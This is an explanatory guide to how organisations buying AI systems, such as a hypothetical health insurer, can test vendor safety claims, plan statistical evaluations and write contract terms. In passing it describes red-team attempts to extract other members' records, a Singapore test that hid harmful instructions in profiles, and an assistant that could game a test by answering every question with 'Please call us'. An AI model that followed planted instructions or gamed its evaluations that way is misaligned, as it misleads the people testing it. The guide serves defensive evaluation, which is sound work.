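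Business buyers may get little from a successful case. The FTC's action against IntelliVision protected them in principle, but customers can't sue under Section 5 because only the FTC can enforce it. The order against Workado required the company to email its subscribers about the settlement, but not to refund them. Texas lets consumers sue under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act but excludes businesses with assets of $25 million or more, which would rule out most large private hospitals. Such a hospital would depend mainly on its contract, and if the contract excludes the vendor's marketing from the agreement, the hospital may not be able to hold the vendor to its advertised error rate.

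## How a buyer can check a claim

Buyers have the most influence over a vendor before they sign a contract, while they can still ask for evidence, test the product and walk away, but many don't use it. In March 2026 techUK, a British technology trade association, held a workshop for vendors, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. Its summary of the workshop, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. It also reports that vendors mostly disclosed too little, and that buyers lacked the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more.

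One workshop can't show how common these problems are, but state contracts suggest a similar pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports an analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of these contracts last a decade or more, so a state that doesn't ask for test results may wait years for another chance.

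### An invented purchase

In this example, a health insurer wants an assistant on its website to explain what each plan covers and look up the status of members' claims. It expects 50,000 conversations a month. The seller built the assistant on another company's model, which it fine-tuned on transcripts of calls to other insurers. The seller claims in its brochure, "Our training data has been cleaned and our model is safe." The company, the product and the figures about them are invented.

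The insurer starts by asking its call-centre staff, nurses and privacy officer what could go wrong. They name four harms:

- The assistant gives a wrong answer about coverage, and a member pays for treatment or delays it as a result.
- A member describes an emergency, such as chest pain, and the assistant doesn't tell them to call for help.
- Someone sees another member's records.
- Some members get worse answers than others, for example because they write in imperfect English.

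The insurer then decides how much failure it can tolerate. Its call-centre staff get about 2% of coverage questions wrong, and it won't accept an assistant that does worse. It also won't tolerate any leak of records. It expects one conversation in 2,000 to involve an emergency, which is 300 a year. If the assistant mishandled 1% of those, it would fail three people a year. That is still too many, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take ten times as many test cases as showing that it is below 1%. The insurer decides to test for 1% and to keep the emergency number permanently visible in the chat window, so that callers can find it whatever the model does.

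The insurer can also use this exercise to decide what to skip. The developer's system card may contain dozens of pages about biological weapons, which matter to the public but won't help the insurer choose an assistant for questions about dental cover.

### Rewriting the claims

The claim about clean training data covers at least two sets of data, the developer's pretraining data and the seller's call transcripts. The insurer is more worried about the transcripts because they contain names and diagnoses that the assistant might repeat. The insurer rewrites the claim as "Before fine-tuning, our filter removed at least 99% of the names, member numbers and diagnoses in the transcripts, measured on a hand-labelled sample." Someone could now test the claim by counting what the filter missed in that sample.

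"Our model is safe" needs several replacements, and they should describe the whole assistant, because that is what members will use:

- The version on sale gives a harmful wrong answer to fewer than 2% of questions about coverage. An answer is harmful if a member who acted on it would pay more or delay treatment, so a spelling mistake doesn't count.
- When a message describes an emergency, the assistant fails to recommend calling emergency services less than 1% of the time.
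- A logged-in member can't get another member's records, whatever the assistant tries to do.
- The assistant is no more likely to fail when a member writes in imperfect English.

The seller may refuse to commit to these figures, which is useful to know before the purchase. If it would accept 5% for coverage questions but not 2%, the insurer learns what the seller is willing to commit to, which is more informative than the brochure.

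### The evidence request

The insurer needs answers from both companies. The seller knows about the call transcripts, the system prompt and its own filters, while the developer knows about pretraining and the tests of the original model. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) points out that federal contractors who build on another company's model may depend on that company to tell them about changes and security incidents. The insurer's seller is in the same position. The insurer should therefore ask the seller to forward the developer's own answers, because a paraphrase may leave out the qualifications.

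The request has eight items:

1. **Version tested.** Give the dated version of the developer's model and of the assistant, and list any differences from the product on sale.
2. **Test conditions.** State the system prompt, tools, filters and settings in use, and whether the tests used single messages or long conversations.
3. **Attacker effort.** Say who attacked the assistant, for how long, with how many attempts, and whether they changed approach after a failure.
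4. **Raw counts.** For each harm, give the number of failures and the number of cases.
5. **Judge error.** Say who or what graded the replies, and how often the grader missed real failures or raised false alarms.
6. **Filter error rates.** For each stage of training, give the share of unwanted material the filter caught, the share of harmless material it removed, and the documents used to measure both.
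7. **Who checked.** Name any outsiders who repeated the work, and say what they could see, who paid them and who controlled their report.
8. **Known failures.** Describe past incidents, weaknesses that remain open and tests with bad results.

Here are weak and strong answers to two of these items:

| Item | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker effort | "Our red team tested the assistant extensively, and it resisted their attacks." | "Two outside testers spent 80 hours trying to read other members' claims in version 3.2, and changed approach after each refusal. They succeeded in 4 of 1,900 attempts. We fixed the weakness in September, and they then failed in 600 new attempts. Against a copy without our filters, they succeeded in 212 of 500." |
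| Filter error rates | "We use industry-leading tools to remove personal data." | "People marked 9,950 names, member numbers and diagnoses in 1,000 transcripts. Our filter caught 9,870 of them, or 99.2%, and masked 1.5% of the harmless words. We trained on 180,000 transcripts. The developer hasn't given us error rates for its own filters." |

The strong answer about attackers shows that the testers were capable, since they often beat the unprotected copy. But 600 attempts without a success only show that the success rate is probably below 0.5%, so an attacker who keeps trying might still succeed. According to the strong answer about filters, the filter missed 80 details in 1,000 transcripts, which suggests that about 14,400 remain in the 180,000 used for training. The insurer should ask how many of these are diagnoses that appear beside a name and check whether the assistant ever repeats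 them.

Many sellers will instead offer a completed AI-CAIQ, the Cloud Security Alliance's standard questionnaire for AI vendors. In it, a vendor states whether it has each of a long list of controls. This saves both sides time but doesn't show how well the controls work. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to check a provider's audit report for gaps that matter for their own use, and to request evidence of controls such as model safety measures. The insurer could attach the relevant items from its own list to each "yes" that matters in the questionnaire.

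### Grading the answers

A simple scale from 0 to 3 is enough. The insurer gives 0 for a slogan or no answer, 1 for a figure without the version, conditions or counts, 2 for an answer detailed enough to dispute, and 3 only for a result that an outsider with enough access has confirmed. A vendor that admits it hasn't measured something also scores 0, but the admission helps the insurer decide what to test.

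A test should be relevant to the buyer's intended use as well as described in detail. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) warns that a model tested for consumer chat may not be suitable for supporting healthcare decisions. Excellent results from a mobile phone company's assistant would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe for healthcare use.

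The insurer shouldn't add up the grades, because a good answer about one harm can't make up for a missing answer about another. A certificate for the seller's risk management, for example, doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers about coverage. The insurer should instead work out which gaps it can fill itself. If the seller has no count of missed emergencies, the insurer can produce one by testing the assistant. But it can't measure the error rate of a filter that the developer ran two years ago, so it should press hardest for the evidence about data.

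If the developer still refuses to give error rates, the claim that the pretraining data was clean remains unsupported. The insurer might buy the assistant anyway, since it can test for the harms it named, but it shouldn't count the claim as a reason to buy. It also shouldn't repeat the claim to its members, because an advertiser needs its own reasonable basis for a claim.

### Planning the test

The insurer takes coverage questions from recorded calls, removes personal details, and asks nurses to write the emergency messages. It doesn't show these test cases to the seller, who could otherwise tune the assistant to pass them, and it writes new cases for later tests. It runs the tests in a copy of the live system, using the exact version of the assistant it would buy.

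For emergencies, the insurer needs to rule out a failure rate above 1%. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 cases without a failure would be enough. But even an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. With a longer test, the insurer can allow a few failures and still rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
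|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 630 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,050 | 5 | 98% | 57% |

The insurer would need half as many cases for a tolerated rate of 2%, and ten times as many for 0.1%. It chooses 1,050 emergency messages. Its nurses can judge each reply in about a minute, so they read all of them, which takes about 18 hours.

Coverage questions take more work because someone has to compare each answer with the plan. The insurer writes 250 questions for each of its 12 plans. Checking all 3,000 replies at five minutes each would take 250 hours, so the insurer has a judge model grade them first. Staff then read every reply the judge flags and a random 600 of the others.

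Suppose the judge flags 150 replies and staff confirm that 21 are harmful. Staff also check 600 replies that the judge did not flag and find none harmful. Allowing for chance in both counts, the true failure rate is very unlikely to be above about 1.7%, so the assistant passes. If staff had found two harmful replies among the 600, the upper limit would have been about 2.2% and the assistant would have failed. An insurer that checked only the flagged replies would have missed those two. Reviewing all 750 replies takes about 63 hours.

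An assistant could also pass this test by answering every question with "Please call us." The insurer therefore counts these answers separately and limits them to 10%.

To test access to records, the insurer replaces the model with a script that requests another member's records by every route the software offers. A single success shows that the access controls have a gap, which a real attacker could use repeatedly, so the insurer doesn't try to estimate a success rate.

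To test for unequal treatment, the insurer writes 500 questions in two versions, one in fluent English and one with mistakes a learner might make. Suppose the assistant answers only one version correctly for 20 of the questions, and in 15 of those it fails the learner's version. If it were equally likely to fail either version, it would fail the learner's version in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time.

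| Harm | Test | Result that stops the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about coverage | 3,000 questions, with staff checking about 750 replies | An upper limit above 2%, or more than 10% non-answers |
| Missed emergency | 1,050 messages, with nurses reading every reply | Six or more failures |
| Leak of another member's records | A script that tries every route | One success |
| Worse answers for some members | 500 questions in two versions | A split against learners that chance would produce less than 5% of the time |

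The insurer writes down these limits before it runs the test. Otherwise, with a launch date approaching, it would be tempted to decide afterwards that 2.2% is close enough.

### A test in Singapore

A recent case from Singapore indicates what this kind of test costs. Under the country's AI assurance sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with specialist testers, AIDX Tech examined a feature of the job site JobStreet. The feature compares a candidate's profile with a job advertisement and explains how well they match.

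AIDX invented the candidates, and JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, paired them with real advertisements. To check for false statements and inconsistent answers, AIDX used 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of their profiles. To check for bias, it copied profiles and changed one detail, such as a sign of the candidate's race or gender, which produced about 5,000 profiles. It also hid harmful instructions in profiles to see whether the system followed them. A judge model scored the replies, and people checked a sample.

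AIDX spent 40 working days on the project, including 15 building the test data. SEEK spent four days, two of them setting up a safe copy of the live system. Both companies also paid for computing. A buyer with one product to test might find this expensive, but it could reuse much of the material when the product changes.

The test had some weaknesses. SEEK ran the cases and sent the output to AIDX, so AIDX had to trust that the output came from the right system. AIDX tried each harmful instruction with only one candidate, and it didn't test for bias by age, marital status or disability. The testers observed that strict guardrails can make a system less useful, which is a good reason for the insurer's limit on non-answers.

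### The decision

Suppose the assistant passes the tests on coverage, emergencies and equal treatment, but the script obtains a stranger's claim history through the document export feature. The insurer halts the purchase. The seller fixes the feature within a week, and the insurer repeats the whole test of access to records, because a change to one part of the system can create a vulnerability in another. The assistant passes, and the insurer decides to buy it.

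If the seller couldn't fix the problem, the insurer could still buy a smaller product that answers coverage questions but has no access to records. Removing a risky function is often cheaper than gathering enough evidence that it is safe.

### What US federal agencies require

The insurer can borrow contract language from the US government. On October 19, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, put a new clause for language models into effect. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations when a language model is a material feature of the product and will receive or produce government data. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its usual regulations, and Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that formal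 rulemaking remains a separate process.

The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools, and that it overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service. The override is powerful because vendors often limit their responsibilities in standard terms that customers accept with a click. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that industry will keep objecting to it.

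FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must supply some documentation and testing methods on request, according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. That requirement concerns the Trump administration's principles on truthfulness and political neutrality, so an agency might not be able to use it to get the results of a jailbreak test.

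Agencies also have to follow Vought's memorandum of December 2025. *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) explains that the memorandum requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their models, but doesn't ban any particular model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Defense Department has since issued its own guidance. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors.

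A right to assess a model helps only if someone uses it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* says that many public agencies buy off-the-shelf AI tools without the expertise to vet vendors' claims. Such an agency could have an excellent contract and still first learn about a failure from news reports.

### Contract terms for the insurer

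The insurer's first contract term should make the rewritten claims binding. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* (2026) recommends doing this for a vendor's marketing claims and its answers to the buyer's questions. If the contract includes the 2% limit, the definition of a harmful answer and the way to measure it, the insurer can enforce the limit when the assistant gets worse.

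The table compares the federal clause, as Legal 500 and FedScoop describe it, with terms the insurer might ask for.

| Event | Federal clause | Insurer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| The seller adds or replaces a model | 30 calendar days' written notice in advance | The same, with early access to the new version for testing |
| The developer retires a model | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's announcement | The same, with a right to leave free of charge if the replacement fails the test |
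| A change weakens guardrails or performance | Notice within 7 calendar days | Notice before any planned change, and a return to the old version on request |
| A security incident affects the customer's data | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates until it is resolved | The same, also covering serious harmful answers and incidents at the developer |
| The customer wants to test the product | The government may run its own assessments and suspend use | The insurer may repeat any of its tests, including attacks, and stop paying while a failure remains unfixed |

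Reading the replies to the coverage and emergency tests takes about 80 hours of staff time, so two people could finish in a week, leaving the seller the rest of the 30 days to fix what they find. The right to retest needs careful wording, because a vendor's standard terms may forbid customers from attacking its product. The seller should also get the developer's permission if the tests will reach the developer's systems.

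The insurer also needs to know if an earlier test turns out to be faulty. One mistake can affect several customers' results, as the fault in Irregular's test environment showed. SC Media's commentary points out that most incident clauses cover only problems in the customer's own project. It recommends requiring the evaluator to report any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's test, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The notice should identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any contact with outside networks and any evidence still missing. The customer should also have the right to make the evaluator check old runs against the faulty configuration.

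In the invented purchase, the seller hired the testers who spent 80 hours attacking the assistant, so the insurer has no contract with them. The insurer should require the seller to put these terms in its agreement with the testers and to pass on any notice within a few days. If the fault affected the 600 failed attacks, the insurer would have less reason to trust the September fix and could ask for a new test.

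### Checking after the purchase

The insurer repeats the full test before every change of model. Between changes, staff read 300 randomly chosen real answers about coverage each month. If 2% of the assistant's answers were harmful, staff would find six on average. The insurer investigates if they find 12 or more. At a steady 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate rose to 5%, the insurer would have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month.

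Emergencies are so rare that a random sample would hardly ever include one. The insurer expects only about 25 a month, so it can search for likely cases and have a nurse read them all. The search will miss some emergencies, so staff should add any that members report by phone.

Buyers also have to keep track of promised repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance tells customers to follow up on critical findings in a provider's audit reports and confirm that the fixes work for their own use. If the seller writes in its next report that it has improved the filter for personal data, the insurer should ask for new error rates.

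techUK also found that vendors regularly switch on AI in products that customers already have under contract, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. For example, the insurer's old email software could start summarising members' medical letters without the testing that its new assistant received. The insurer's ordinary software contracts should require vendors to give notice and get its consent before they activate such a feature.

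### Buyers without bargaining power

A small clinic couldn't negotiate most of these terms. An article in Observer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of language models, and that dominant providers can change their terms without negotiating. Customers on cheap plans may have less protection. According to the article, after GitHub changed its rules early in 2026, organisations on lower-tier plans found that their private data was being used to train AI models. A small buyer should check whether the protections it has read about apply to the plan it can afford.

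A buyer can send the evidence request to several sellers for free and compare their answers. It can also ask for terms that a seller already gives other customers. A company that supplies federal agencies under the GSA clause needs a process for announcing model changes and incidents, and adding another customer to the list would take little extra work. Australia's government has published model contract clauses for AI, which a buyer without a lawyer can use as a starting point.

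The law will require some vendors to give buyers documents. TechTarget reports that from January 2027, Colorado will require developers of certain automated decision-making systems to tell the businesses that use them about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The Colorado law is more likely to cover a system that helps decide insurance claims than an assistant that only answers questions.

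A small test is also worth running. Sixty realistic cases take an afternoon, and a product that fails 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least one of them. Passing all sixty doesn't prove the product is good enough for emergencies, but a few failures may be enough to rule it out.

Small buyers can share the cost of a larger test. If ten small insurers split the 44 working days that the Singapore test took, each would pay for 4.4 days. They could share the emergency messages and the attacks on access to records, though each would have to write questions about its own plans. US states already share contracts, with one state negotiating terms that others can adopt. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same bad terms, so a group of buyers needs at least one member who knows what to ask for.

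Observer recommends short contracts where possible, because the technology changes quickly. A small buyer may benefit more from being able to leave after a month than from a promise it can't afford to enforce in court. It should keep its own copy of its data and test cases so that it can try a competitor's product.

The most dependable option is to limit what the product does. The clinic could let an AI assistant draft replies to patients and have a receptionist check each one before sending it. The assistant would have no access to medical records, and the clinic would need much less evidence than the insurer did.
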